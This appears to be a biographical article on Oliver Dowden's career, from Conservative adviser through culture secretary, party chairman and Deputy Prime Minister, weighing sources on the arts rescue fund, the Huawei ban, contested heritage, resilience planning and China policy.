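# Oliver Dowden: from Cameron adviser to UK Deputy Prime Minister

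## Adviser, MP and junior minister, 2004 to 2020

Sir Oliver Dowden (born 1 August 1978) is a British Conservative politician who served as Deputy Prime Minister from April 2023 to July 2024. He has been the Member of Parliament (MP) for Hertsmere, a constituency in southern Hertfordshire on the edge of London, since 2015. Since November 2024 he has been a backbencher, an MP who holds no post in the government or the official opposition.

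Before he entered Parliament, Dowden spent about nine years working for the Conservative Party or a Conservative Prime Minister, mostly out of public view.

### Party headquarters and Downing Street

Dowden grew up in the Hertfordshire villages of Park Street and Bricket Wood, went to Parmiter's School, a partially selective state comprehensive, and read law at Trinity Hall, Cambridge. His father worked in a factory and his mother at Boots, the chemist chain, according to Freddie Hayward's New Statesman profile, *Who is the real Oliver Dowden?* (2023). His family was not political, but at 13 he put a Conservative poster in his bedroom window for the 1992 election.

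In 2004 Dowden joined the Conservative Research Department, the unit at party headquarters that researches policy and briefs politicians for debates and interviews. David Cameron and George Osborne, later Prime Minister and Chancellor, had both worked there early in their careers. Dowden left in 2007 for the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and returned in early 2009 to work alongside Andy Coulson, who ran the party's communications. These dates come from Jane Merrick's report for The Independent, *'Olive' in charge after No 10 shake-up* (2012). Hayward writes, less precisely, that Dowden spent the 2000s in senior jobs at headquarters, including political director and head of the Research Department. Dowden may well have held both titles, but he did not spend the whole decade there.

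Several profiles also describe Dowden as a lawyer, but the evidence is only strong enough to call him a law graduate. Mace Magazine's *Oliver Dowden* calls him "a trained lawyer", which could refer only to his degree. An undated profile, *Dowden, Oliver*, says he worked as a lawyer in the City of London and as a teacher in Japan. He could have held both jobs between university and 2004, but the same profile dates his resignation as party chairman a year too early. ConservativeHome, a news site for Conservative activists, reviewed the backgrounds of 30 parliamentary candidates in *The Conservative Commons intake of 2015* (2015) and counted eight lawyers. It did not include Dowden among them, but mentioned him separately as someone who had read law at university.

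During his first spell at headquarters, Dowden helped Michael Howard, then the party's leader, prepare for Prime Minister's Questions (PMQs), the weekly half-hour when MPs question the Prime Minister, or a deputy if the Prime Minister is away. Cameron, Osborne and Boris Johnson were on the same team. When Cameron became Prime Minister in May 2010, he took Dowden into Downing Street as a special adviser. Special advisers are political appointees who work for a minister and draw a state salary but are exempt from the civil service's impartiality rule.

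Accounts of his job there conflict. Mace Magazine wrongly lists him as Cameron's chief of staff from 2010 to 2015, a post Ed Llewellyn held. Hayward describes him as deputy chief of staff from the start. Merrick's report is the best evidence because she was writing about the promotion itself, in October 2012. She reported that Dowden had been the Prime Minister's political adviser and that Cameron was now making him deputy chief of staff under Llewellyn. So he held that better-known title for about two and a half of his five years there.

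Cameron promoted Dowden after seven months that Merrick called disastrous for the government, when the Conservatives trailed Labour in the polls and the Prime Minister wanted more control over his own office. Dowden's speciality in political communications was finding and using opponents' weaknesses, and Merrick reported that people compared him with Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's combative press chief. Dowden described the work to an American interviewer as "day-to-day crisis management", then laughed and added that they were not permanently in crisis. The interview brought him some unwelcome press attention at home.

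Much of Dowden's job was helping Cameron rehearse for PMQs. On Wednesday mornings he played Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, so that Cameron could practise his answers. He also brought Cameron bad news so often that Cameron nicknamed him "the undertaker".

Dowden also helped to deal with the "plebgate" affair. In September 2012 a police officer guarding the Downing Street gate accused Andrew Mitchell, the chief whip (the minister who keeps the party's MPs in line when they vote), of calling him a "pleb". According to Hayward, Dowden sat for hours in the basement of Number 10 with Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and the Prime Minister's most senior civil service adviser, going through security camera footage to work out what had happened. Dowden's job evidently went far beyond speeches and strategy. Even so, Merrick wrote a few weeks later that Number 10's response to the affair had looked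 weak.

By the time of the 2015 election, Dowden was playing Nigel Farage, then leader of the anti-EU party UKIP, in practice sessions for the television debates. Kate Fall, another of Cameron's advisers, recalled in her memoir *The Gatekeeper* that he took the role reluctantly because he was trying to become an MP and did not want the casting to leak. After the election he received a CBE, a national honour, for his work as deputy chief of staff.

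### Winning Hertsmere

Dowden had reached the longlist for another seat, Croydon South, in 2013. He got a better chance in July 2014, when James Clappison, Hertsmere's Conservative MP since 1992, announced that he would leave at the next election. The Spectator's *James Clappison didn't stand down, his association pushed him* reported that the local Conservative association had declined to adopt him again because it wanted someone else. This procedure is gentler than deselection, and it let Clappison present his departure as a voluntary retirement. Early Westminster gossip suggested that Boris Johnson would take the seat.

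Hertsmere was a safe Conservative seat, so the candidate chosen by local members could expect to become the MP. The association skipped the usual longlist and picked four finalists directly from the applications, with a selection meeting on 7 October 2014. ConservativeHome reported that people in Westminster rated Dowden among the government's ablest advisers. One of his rivals was the deputy leader of Hertfordshire County Council, who had a stronger record in local politics. Another was Rishi Sunak, a businessman who had co-founded an investment firm. Dowden had met Sunak while working at party headquarters, where part of his job was to scout for talent on the list of approved candidates.

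Dowden won more than half of the votes in the first round. A week later, ConservativeHome's *The final four in the Richmond selection are named* (2014) noted that Sunak had come second. By then Sunak was a finalist for the Yorkshire seat he went on to represent. Hayward remarks that a close observer of the party in 2015, asked which of the two was more likely to become Prime Minister, would probably have replied by asking who Sunak was.

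The result looks less inevitable when compared with how other advisers did that year. ConservativeHome studied 30 candidates in seats the party already held, and Dowden was the only special adviser among them. Almost half had served in local government, but he had not. Two of Theresa May's advisers, Nick Timothy and Stephen Parkinson, reached the longlist in Richmond and got no further. ConservativeHome suggested that local members had turned against professional politicians or that fewer advisers now wanted to be MPs, but did not choose between these explanations. The failures in Richmond fit the first a little better, since Timothy and Parkinson clearly wanted seats.

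Dowden emphasised his ties to the area. His website quoted him on the night as saying that he was born "just outside Radlett", a town in the constituency, and that "for me this is like coming home". He promised to defend the Green Belt, the ring of protected countryside around London, and to press for good train services. ConservativeHome suggested that local roots could help a candidate like him. They probably did, though nobody polled the members on their reasons.

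He has won the seat four times. The figures below come from UK Parliament's *Oliver Dowden Elections won*. The majority is his lead in votes over the runner-up.

| General election | Votes | Share of vote | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 29,696 | 59.3% | 18,461 |
| June 2017 | 31,928 | 61.1% | 16,951 |
| December 2019 | 32,651 | 62.5% | 21,313 |
| July 2024 | 21,451 | 44.7% | 7,992 |

In 2017 his vote rose but his majority fell, because the runner-up gained more than he did. The drop in 2024 was much larger, though new constituency boundaries make the comparison with 2019 inexact. UK Parliament's *Hertsmere* puts the fall in his share at 20.2 percentage points, more than the table implies, presumably because it starts from an estimate of how the redrawn seat would have voted in 2019. Labour, in second place, gained only 6.9 points, while Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives,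 rose from zero to 13.7 per cent. These totals cannot show how individual voters switched, but they suggest that competition on the right reduced his lead more than Labour's gains did.

Dowden made his first speech in the Commons on 17 June 2015 and joined the select committees on public petitions and on public administration and the constitution. He was later parliamentary private secretary to the defence secretary, an unpaid post as a minister's aide that is often a first step towards ministerial office. His stated priorities as a constituency MP were transport, schools, the countryside and opposition to anti-Semitism. The last was particularly important locally because his seat had one of the largest Jewish electorates in Britain.

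### Brexit, the Cabinet Office and Boris Johnson

The Jersey Evening Post's *Oliver Dowden* records that Dowden voted Remain in the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, and he campaigned on Cameron's side. After Leave won, he supported Brexit because, he said, he respected the verdict of the British people. He could take this position without changing his mind about whether leaving was wise, and it was usual among Conservatives who had voted Remain and wanted a future in the party.

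Theresa May, Cameron's successor, gave him his first ministerial job on 9 January 2018, as parliamentary secretary in the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office coordinates the British government and supports the Prime Minister and cabinet. Parliamentary secretary is the lowest of the three main ranks of minister. He already knew the department from his five years next door in Downing Street. He used the title Minister for Implementation. According to CogX's *Oliver Dowden*, a speaker's biography for a technology conference, he was in charge of opening up public appointments and improving the government's digital services, and his priorities included a review of artificial intelligence across departments.

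Dowden's largest problem came within days of his appointment, when Carillion, a construction and services company that held many public contracts, went into liquidation in January 2018. When a supplier of that size fails, the state has to find someone else to provide meals and cleaning for schools and hospitals. Dowden led the government's plans to reform procurement, the process by which public bodies choose and manage their suppliers. He set out the plans in The Times in July 2018, under the headline "How we will stop a Carillion-style collapse happening again". He was still a parliamentary secretary when he wrote the article, though some accounts link this work to the more senior title he received a year later.

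A Conservative leadership election led to Dowden's promotion. May announced in May 2019 that she would resign, having failed to get her Brexit agreement through Parliament. Johnson was the best known of the candidates to succeed her, but many Conservative MPs distrusted him. Dowden, Sunak and Robert Jenrick, all junior ministers by then, interviewed him for an hour at Jenrick's house. In a joint article in The Times on 5 June, headlined "The Tories are in deep peril. Only Boris Johnson can save us", they argued that no other candidate could protect both the party and the country from Jeremy Corbyn, the left-wing Labour leader.

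Hayward credits the article with reassuring other MPs, because many people saw its three signatories as the party's future. That is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement from four years later, and Johnson was already the favourite. The Spectator reported in July 2019 that Dowden had also backed Johnson for the leadership in 2016, just after they had taken opposite sides in the referendum. Johnson did not stand that time, so Dowden gained nothing from his support. This earlier backing suggests that the 2019 endorsement was more than a Cameron ally's sudden switch to the likely winner.

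This time it led to promotion for all three when Johnson took office on 24 July 2019. The government's *Full list of new ministerial and government appointments* (2019) lists Jenrick as housing secretary, Sunak as Chief Secretary to the Treasury, and Dowden as Paymaster General and Minister for the Cabinet Office. Paymaster General is an old title that ministers usually hold together with another job, and Dowden's work was in the second post. He remained in the Cabinet Office, where Michael Gove was now the senior minister.

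Dowden attended cabinet from July 2019 and became a full member on 13 February 2020, when Johnson made him Culture Secretary. The official list puts two asterisks after his name, the mark for a minister who "attends Cabinet" without being a full member. Sunak had the same mark, but Jenrick did not need it because he was a secretary of state. Hayward dates Dowden's first cabinet position to February 2020, though Dowden himself wrote on Facebook in July 2019 that he was "honoured and delighted to join the Cabinet", in a post reproduced in MyNewsMag's *Hertsmere MP Oliver Dowden promoted to Paymaster General* (2019).

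## Culture Secretary and party chairman, 2020 to 2022

Dowden's new department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), funded the national museums and much of the arts. It also set policy on broadcasting, telecoms networks, data protection, gambling, tourism, charities and sport. Less than six weeks after he took charge, the first Covid lockdown closed almost every venue the department supported.

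### The arts rescue package

By June 2020 DCMS estimated that the cultural sectors had lost 95 per cent of their commercial income. The government's furlough scheme subsidised the wages of most of the workforce, but many theatres and music venues had small reserves. Officials expected large numbers of them to run out of money around the end of September.

Dowden negotiated a £1.57 billion support package for the arts with Sunak, who was now Chancellor. The Royal Opera House and the Music Venue Trust were among the bodies that welcomed it (Drake, 2020). The headline of Drake's report, *Rishi Sunak announces new £1.57billion support package to 'protect' the Arts*, credited Sunak. Dowden may not have minded, as an ally told Hayward that he was willing to do the work and let someone else benefit, "which is a rarity in politics".

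Most of the money went into grants. The breakdown below comes from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Culture Recovery Fund* (2021). Arm's-length bodies are organisations, such as Arts Council England, that ministers fund but do not run.

| Part of the package | £ million |
|---|---|
| Grants for running costs, England | 880 |
| Loans, England | 270 |
| Grants for building work, England | 120 |
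| Extra funding for arm's-length bodies, England | 100 |
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 188 |
| Administration | 15 |

Ministers set the criteria but did not decide individual awards. Applicants had to show that they had been financially sound before the pandemic, had tried every other source of money and mattered culturally, nationally or to their own area. Four arm's-length bodies awarded the grants, and a new board of members invited by ministers approved the loans. DCMS aimed to save three-quarters of the organisations at risk.

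DCMS had originally meant to pay successful applicants by the end of September 2020. The National Audit Office found that by 19 February 2021 the four bodies had awarded £830 million but paid out only £495 million. Ministers objected to the resulting headlines, replying in the UK government's *Response to media coverage on National Audit Office report* that over 80 per cent of first-round grant money had reached recipients and that the rest would follow by early April. Both sets of figures can be right, because the auditors had stopped counting in February.

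In *COVID 19* (2021), MPs on the Public Accounts Committee credited officials with reaching more than 5,000 organisations through the Culture Recovery Fund and keeping fraud low. But they also found that DCMS knew little about how the fund had affected freelancers, festivals and suppliers such as lighting companies, and that it called the fund good value without being able to explain how it would measure that. A later evaluation by the consultancy Ecorys was more favourable. Its main figures, as reported in AIM's *New report shows success of Culture Recovery Fund*, were nearly 220,000 jobs and 5,000 organisations supported. Some of those organisations would have survived without the fund, so the figures don't show how many it saved, but it clearly reached a large part of the sector.

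The loans have caused more trouble. Arts Council England had never managed a loan book before. The Public Accounts Committee's *DCMS management of COVID-19 loans* (2025) found "severe weaknesses from the start" in how the department handled £474 million of loans to culture and sport. The department's top civil servant called some of the committee's findings "inaccurate", according to Civil Service World's *'Inaccurate': DCMS perm sec questions criticism of Covid loans accountability 'gap'*.

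Most of the losses so far are in sport. Cultural bodies borrowed £256 million of the total, according to the UK government's *Evaluation of the management of the Sport and Culture Loan Book* (2025). By October 2024 two had become insolvent, and Arts Professional's *DCMS expects to lose over £25m in Covid loan repayments* put the loss at £2.5 million, about 1 per cent of that lending. Three top-tier rugby union clubs failed owing £41.6 million. Over half of all borrowers had not yet begun to repay, so arts losses could still rise sharply. Both loan schemes began under Dowden, though much of the management that MPs criticised came after he left.

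### Huawei and the 5G network

In January 2020, shortly before Dowden became Culture Secretary, the government barred the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from the sensitive core of the 5G mobile network and capped its share of the outer network, which connects phones to masts, at 35 per cent. In May the United States imposed sanctions that cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for future Huawei equipment, because the company would have to use substitute chips.

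On 14 July Dowden told MPs that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* records that the National Security Council, chaired by Johnson, made the decision that day. Dowden had to defend it in public and prepare the legislation.

Dowden estimated that this and earlier restrictions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The BBC's *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027* reported several objections. Huawei predicted higher bills and a slower network, and China's ambassador called the decision "disappointing and wrong". Labour's Chi Onwurah accused ministers of negligence for letting the situation get this far. Some Conservative MPs wanted the equipment removed before the next election, but he answered that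 a shorter timetable would raise the risk of disruption to phone networks. BT and Vodafone had already warned of blackouts.

Ministers cited cyber security advice for the ban on Huawei's 5G equipment. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, wrote that the government had given in to pressure from Washington and from Conservative MPs. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the US sanctions were a form of pressure and also changed what Huawei could put in its products.

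Dowden promised to put removal into law before the next election, and the government did. Parliament passed the necessary powers in November 2021, and in October 2022 Michelle Donelan, his successor but one, used them to bind 35 operators. Progress since then has been real but uneven:

- BT reportedly missed the deadline of December 2023 for clearing its network core, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024).
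- BT has since removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and from most of its 4G network, its technology chief said in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). The company has put the cost of the ban at £500 million, City A.M.'s *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reported.
- Across the industry the work has taken longer than expected, according to Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*. His main source runs a company that installs signal boosters, and so has a commercial interest in complaints about reception.

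There is no public record of whether each operator has met its deadlines. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it did not hold a list of breaches and suggested asking the science and technology ministry. The final deadline is still a year away.

### Football, online safety and data

Dowden's quickest success was against the European Super League. On 18 April 2021 twelve leading football clubs, six of them English, announced a breakaway competition in which the founders would keep their places whatever their results. Its backers said big clubs needed more income after the pandemic. Dowden called the plan "tone-deaf", told MPs that the government would do whatever it took to stop it, and brought forward a promised review of how football was run. All six English clubs pulled out within two days of his statement.

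Hayward reports that Dowden's friends cite the episode as proof of his judgement. He read the public mood correctly, but supporters, players and the football authorities were also fighting the plan, and the clubs gave up before the government had used any of the powers it was threatening to use. The review mattered more in the long run because it recommended an independent regulator for English football, which Parliament created in 2025.

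In May 2021 Dowden published the draft Online Safety Bill, which developed proposals from Theresa May's government. It would make social media and search companies responsible for tackling illegal content and protecting children, and let Ofcom fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The largest platforms would also have to address material that was legal but harmful to adults. Free speech campaigners warned that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe. Dowden pointed to clauses protecting journalism and political debate, but his successors accepted much of the objection and dropped the duties on legal material for adults in 2022. The rest of the bill became law in October 2023.

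His data reforms took longer. Brexit had allowed Britain to change the data protection rules it inherited from the European Union, and Dowden argued that lighter rules would help business and research. In August 2021 he announced plans for data-sharing agreements with countries including Australia and South Korea, and in September the government began consulting on changes to the law. The main risk was that the EU, which had agreed only that June to let personal data flow freely to Britain, might end that arrangement if the two sets of rules became too different. Parliament did not pass the resulting bill before the 2024 election, and Labour revived parts of it in a 2025 Act. DCMS had also prepared the National AI Strategy, which was published a week after Dowden left.

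The department's Counter Disinformation Unit looked for false claims about Covid online and alerted social media companies to posts that seemed to break their rules. It drew little attention until after Dowden had left the department. In 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch and The Daily Telegraph accused it of monitoring people who had criticised lockdowns, including academics. The government replied that the unit followed trends in public posts, never tracked individuals, and had not referred the people named in the Telegraph's report to the platforms.

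Officials could hardly follow a trend without reading what particular people wrote, so files that mention critics do not prove a plan to silence them, but they do make the flat denial about tracking individuals harder to accept. The Telegraph described Dowden as having led the unit, though being answerable for it as secretary of state did not mean he ran it.

### Statues, museums and the Benin Bronzes

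In June 2020 protesters in Bristol pulled down a statue of Edward Colston, a slave trader, and institutions came under pressure to remove other monuments. Dowden's answer, which he later called "moreist" rather than "Maoist", was to "retain and explain" such objects by leaving them in place and adding an account of their history. In a letter of 22 September to the national museums and other arm's-length bodies, *HM Government position on contested heritage* (2020), he argued that statues help to teach people about the past "with all its faults", and that museums should use them to explain both its good and bad sides.

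Museum staff objected more to the instructions that came with that argument than to the argument itself. Dowden told them that he expected their approach to match the government's, that they should not act out of "activism or politics", and that they must notify his department before making any public statement about it. He added that impartiality was especially important with a difficult spending review approaching. The Museums Association's *Dowden letter on contested heritage stokes fears of government interference* (2020) records the association's reply that national museums answer mainly to their trustees and that the letter implied they could lose money if they disobeyed. The same article describes internal emails in which officials pressured the Museum of the Home, in east London, before its board decided to keep a statue of Robert Geffrye, who had profited from the slave trade.

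It was also unclear what "retain" required of museums in practice, since they can show only part of what they own and move objects in and out of storage all the time. The Royal Historical Society's *Historians on ‘Contested Heritage’* (2021) makes this point and also mentions a trustee who had to sign what it calls a "loyalty oath" to the policy before reappointment.

Dowden defended the policy by arguing that publicly funded bodies should serve the whole country and stay out of politics. The principle is reasonable, but he undercut it by asking them to adopt the government's position on a political dispute in the name of impartiality. The policy outlasted his tenure. The UK government's *‘Retain and explain’ guidance published to protect historic statues* makes keeping a monument in place the starting point for anyone responsible for one.

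He took a similar line on the Benin Bronzes, sculptures and plaques that British forces looted in 1897 from Benin City, in what is now Nigeria. Nigeria wants them back. Dowden told Channel 4 News in September 2021 that museums had often acquired their collections in "questionable circumstances". But he called the British Museum a "world repository of heritage" where people could see the bronzes, and said it could still share them. The law bars the British Museum from giving away most of its collection. The Horniman Museum in south London, one of the bodies that received his 2020 letter, had more freedom, and in 2022 it transferred ownership of 72 objects from Benin to Nigeria.

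### Party chairman

Johnson moved Dowden out of DCMS on 15 September 2021 and made him co-chairman of the Conservative Party, alongside Ben Elliot. Dowden stayed in the cabinet as minister without portfolio. When he arrived at party headquarters, where he had started working in 2004, he told staff to prepare for the next election.

In his best-remembered speech from this period, given in Washington on 14 February 2022, Dowden told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the West was going through a "painful woke psychodrama" that sapped its confidence. He called the ideology behind it "a dangerous form of decadence". "Woke" is a label, now used mostly by critics, for activism against racism and other social injustice.

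Critics thought this was an act. Dowden had worked for Cameron, who wanted a more socially liberal party, and was now attacking new social movements for a Prime Minister who stood to gain from the argument. One commentator called him a "thuggish censor". Hayward is inclined to think he meant it. In Washington, Dowden complained that campaigners who talked about white privilege treated his parents' circumstances as irrelevant, and he has often recalled his grandmother's laments about national decline in the 1970s. A former aide said that "retain and explain" would have sounded very left-wing ten years earlier.

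Much of this evidence comes from Dowden himself and people who like him. But he had taken these positions before it was his job to rally the party, and they fit his lifelong attachment to churches, stately homes and the Last Night of the Proms. His tone did change. In his letter to museums, he acknowledged that some statues honoured people whose actions were deeply offensive, but by April 2022 he was denouncing "lefty municipal militants" over changes to street names. He probably believed the argument and also sharpened it for party use.

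It did not help the Conservatives at the polls. On 23 June 2022 they lost the Wakefield by-election to Labour and the by-election in Tiverton and Honiton, previously a very safe Devon seat, to the Liberal Democrats. Dowden resigned early the next morning. He wrote to Johnson that "we cannot carry on with business as usual" and that "somebody must take responsibility". He pledged his loyalty to the party but did not mention loyalty to Johnson.

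Revelations about lockdown parties in Downing Street had already damaged Johnson, and 148 of his own MPs had voted to remove him on 6 June, while 211 had backed him. Dowden was the first cabinet minister to leave in the government's final weeks, but no other minister followed him at once. On 5 July, Sunak and the health secretary, Sajid Javid, resigned after Downing Street gave misleading accounts of what Johnson had known about sexual misconduct allegations against Chris Pincher, the deputy chief whip. Dozens of ministers and aides followed, and on 7 July Johnson announced that he would resign.

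Dowden, Sunak and Jenrick had declared in 2019 that only Johnson could save the party, but by July 2022 none of them was still in his cabinet. Johnson had sacked Jenrick in the 2021 reshuffle, and Dowden and Sunak had resigned within a fortnight of each other. On 8 July Dowden backed Sunak to replace Johnson.

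## Deputy Prime Minister, opposition and the back benches, 2022 to 2026

In his first bid to become Prime Minister, Sunak led every round of voting among Conservative MPs in July 2022, but in September the party's members chose Liz Truss by 57 per cent to 43. Hayward writes that Dowden managed Sunak's campaign. Others say Mel Stride, a former Treasury minister, managed it, so the two probably shared the work.

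Truss gave Dowden no job, but her government collapsed within weeks, after unfunded tax cuts in its "mini-budget" alarmed the financial markets. Dowden backed Sunak again in October. No other candidate reached the 100 nominations required, so Sunak became Prime Minister on 25 October without a members' vote. That day he made Dowden Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. The holder nominally oversees an estate belonging to the monarch, but this takes little time, so prime ministers usually give the title to a senior minister in the Cabinet Office.

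### A title without powers

No law creates the office of Deputy Prime Minister or sets out its duties. A prime minister can give the title to any colleague or leave it vacant, and nobody held it between 2015 and 2021. The deputy has no right to take over if the Prime Minister resigns or dies. Any power the deputy has comes from their other posts and the Prime Minister's confidence.

Dowden's legal powers came from a less well-known title, Secretary of State in the Cabinet Office. The government's biography, *The Rt Hon Oliver Dowden CBE MP*, dates his appointment to 9 February 2023. Acts of Parliament usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", which a Chancellor of the Duchy is not. Sunak probably created the post because he had just broken up the business department and moved its unit for screening takeovers on security grounds to the Cabinet Office. The post lapsed when Dowden left.

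Dowden became Deputy Prime Minister on 21 April 2023. Dominic Raab, who was both deputy and justice secretary, resigned that day after an inquiry by the barrister Adam Tolley upheld some of the bullying complaints against him. Sunak split Raab's roles, making Alex Chalk justice secretary and Dowden deputy. Dowden also kept his existing post.

Hayward thought the promotion only made official what was already happening. Sunak turned to Dowden when departments disagreed, and Dowden worked closely with the Prime Minister's political aides, including James Forsyth and Rupert Yorke. One Conservative MP told Hayward that Dowden was "like a polite hotel manager who hopes you've enjoyed your stay". In September 2023 the New Statesman ranked him tenth on its list of the most powerful people on the British right.

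In May 2023 Dowden's department, the Cabinet Office, passed entries from Boris Johnson's official diaries to the police because they appeared to show further breaches of lockdown rules. Johnson's supporters, who had little reason to trust Dowden after he resigned the previous summer, suspected him of being involved. He denied it, and nobody has produced evidence that he was.

### Sudan and Prime Minister's Questions

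Dowden was already used to chairing Cobra, the government's emergencies committee. In December 2022 he had led its meetings on a wave of public sector strikes, when ministers arranged for soldiers to drive ambulances and check passports.

Fighting broke out in Sudan on 15 April 2023, six days before Dowden became Deputy Prime Minister. According to Hayward, he chaired eight Cobra meetings during the evacuation. British forces flew out embassy staff on the weekend of 22 April, but flights for other British nationals did not begin until the 25th. MPs complained that some European countries had moved faster. The government at first limited places to British passport holders and their close families, then relented and accepted NHS doctors with the right to live in Britain.

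By early May Britain had brought out about 2,450 people, which the government called the largest evacuation by any Western country. Dowden's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's. The Foreign Office and the armed forces ran the operation, while the chair of Cobra had to get departments to agree quickly.

Dowden's most visible duty was standing in for Sunak at Prime Minister's Questions, usually because Sunak was abroad. He did so five times, on 17 May, 7 June, 5 July and 12 July 2023 and on 24 April 2024. He had long coached others for these sessions. His opponent was Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, who in April 2024 accused him of stabbing Johnson in the back to install a "pint-sized loser", a jibe at Sunak's height and his defeat by Truss.

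Dowden also looked after day-to-day government business when Sunak went on holiday in August 2023, and in September he spoke for Britain at the UN General Assembly.

### Preparing for disasters

Most of Dowden's policy work was on resilience, the government's term for preparing for emergencies and recovering from them. In December 2022 he published a Resilience Framework, which promised more effort on prevention and a yearly report to Parliament. On 23 April 2023, his third day as deputy, the government tested a new system that sends a loud warning to every compatible phone in an area. About 80 per cent of phones received the alert. Many customers of the Three network did not, and the Welsh version contained a garbled word. In December 2024 the government used the system to warn roughly three million people of Storm Darragh.

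The National Risk Register is the public version of a secret government assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. Earlier editions had been vague, but Dowden's edition, published on 3 August 2023, covered 89 risks and drew directly on the secret assessment so that businesses and local emergency planners could see more of what ministers saw.

For each risk, officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version they thought plausible enough to plan for. They scored its impact and likelihood from one to five, looking two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. A pandemic scored five for impact and four for likelihood, and a likelihood score of four meant a 5 to 25 per cent chance.

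The 2023 register gave more detail, including notes on how each scenario might vary, but it still had a weakness of earlier planning, as it was built around one scenario per risk. The public inquiry into Covid concluded in July 2024 that planners before 2020 had relied too heavily on single worst-case scenarios, in particular an influenza pandemic, and had thought too little about preventing the worst.

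Dowden was also responsible for carrying out the UK Biological Security Strategy of June 2023. It covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, whether they threatened people, animals or plants, and aimed to make Britain resilient to them by 2030. The government said it was investing about £1.5 billion a year in this work. The plans included a network to spot outbreaks early and a "biothreats radar" to bring together information on possible dangers. Dowden had only about a year to carry out the strategy, which is too short to judge him on a 2030 target.

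He also wanted households to prepare. In December 2023 he suggested keeping torches, candles and a battery-powered radio at home. On 22 May 2024 he launched a website with similar advice, but it got little attention because Sunak called a general election that afternoon.

### Foreign takeovers and China

Economic security meant stopping other states from using trade, investment or research to harm Britain. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government of certain deals in 17 sensitive areas, and lets a secretary of state impose conditions on a purchase or block it. In January 2024 Dowden used the Act to set a condition on closer work between Vodafone and its largest shareholder, e&, a telecoms company controlled by the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He allowed it provided that Vodafone set up a committee to oversee work affecting national security.

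Investors complained that the Act caught too many harmless deals, and in November 2023 Dowden asked businesses how to narrow it. But he was also looking for gaps, and in April 2024 he raised the possibility of controls on British investment abroad. That month he also joined the head of MI5, the domestic security service, to warn university leaders that hostile states were targeting their research.

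Most of his public announcements on security concerned China. As Culture Secretary he had defended removing Huawei from the 5G network, and in November 2022 he told departments to stop installing Chinese-made surveillance cameras at sensitive sites. On 16 March 2023 he banned TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from government devices. Ministers feared that Beijing could get hold of users' data. Dowden called the ban a precaution and "good cyber hygiene".

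Rayner complained that Dowden had acted late. The European Commission and Canada had announced similar bans in February. Other MPs thought the TikTok ban was too narrow because it didn't cover personal phones, including those of ministers. Dowden replied that few officials used TikTok for work and that people should make their own choices about their own phones. Grant Shapps, a cabinet colleague, soon announced on TikTok that he would stay on the app. A week later, Parliament went further and blocked the app on its network as well as its devices. TikTok said that the bans were based on misconceptions and geopolitics.

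Dowden's statement of 25 March 2024 covered two cyber operations. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into the Electoral Commission's systems in 2021 and 2022 and gained access to copies of the electoral registers, which held the details of about 40 million voters. Separately, APT31, a group linked to the Chinese state, had almost certainly probed the email accounts of MPs and peers in 2021. Most of those targeted were critics of Beijing, and Dowden said the attempt had failed. He announced sanctions on two people and one company, and the Foreign Office summoned a Chinese diplomat. The United States charged seven alleged members of the group on the same day. China denied the accusations.

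Several of the targeted MPs were unimpressed. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, compared the statement to an elephant giving birth to a mouse. He and others wanted the government to call China a threat and put it in the stricter tier of a planned register of people working for foreign states. Dowden said ministers had not yet decided, but the hacking would have "a very strong bearing" on their decision.

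The critics had the better case on speed, as the government took three years to respond publicly to the attack on MPs' email. The election came before any decision on the stricter tier, and when the register opened in July 2025, Labour placed Russia and Iran in that tier but not China. The Electoral Commission was also at fault. In July 2024 the data protection regulator reprimanded it for failing to install security updates that would have closed the hackers' way in.

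### Calling the election

Sunak called the election for 4 July 2024, although he could have waited until January 2025 and most of Westminster expected an autumn vote. Newspapers, including The Times, reported that Dowden was among those who favoured going early. Isaac Levido, who ran the Conservative campaign, wanted to wait.

The argument for a July election was that things might get worse. Inflation had just fallen to 2.3 per cent, but there was little money for another tax cut in the autumn, prisons were nearly full, and more small boats would cross the Channel in the summer weather. Waiting would have given voters longer to feel the benefit of lower inflation and the party more time to select candidates.

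The Conservatives won 121 seats, the fewest in their history. They had polled very badly for well over a year, so they would probably have lost an autumn election too, though perhaps less heavily. Accounts of who said what relied largely on unnamed insiders, who had good reason to distance themselves from the decision once the campaign began badly. These accounts are good evidence that Dowden supported an early date, but not that he persuaded Sunak.

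Dowden kept his seat with a much smaller majority. His knighthood was announced on polling day, in the honours list marking the end of the Parliament.

### Opposition and the back benches

Sunak stayed on as leader while the party chose a successor, and from 8 July Dowden held the shadow versions of his old jobs, Deputy Prime Minister and Chancellor of the Duchy. On 19 July a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, disrupting flights and GP surgeries. Dowden, who had been the minister in charge of such emergencies until two and a half weeks earlier, replied for the Conservatives when the government made a statement to MPs.

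He last faced Rayner at PMQs on 23 October, a week before the Budget, with their roles reversed. He pressed her on whether Labour's promise not to raise taxes on "working people" covered small business owners. She joked that she would miss their "battle of the gingers".

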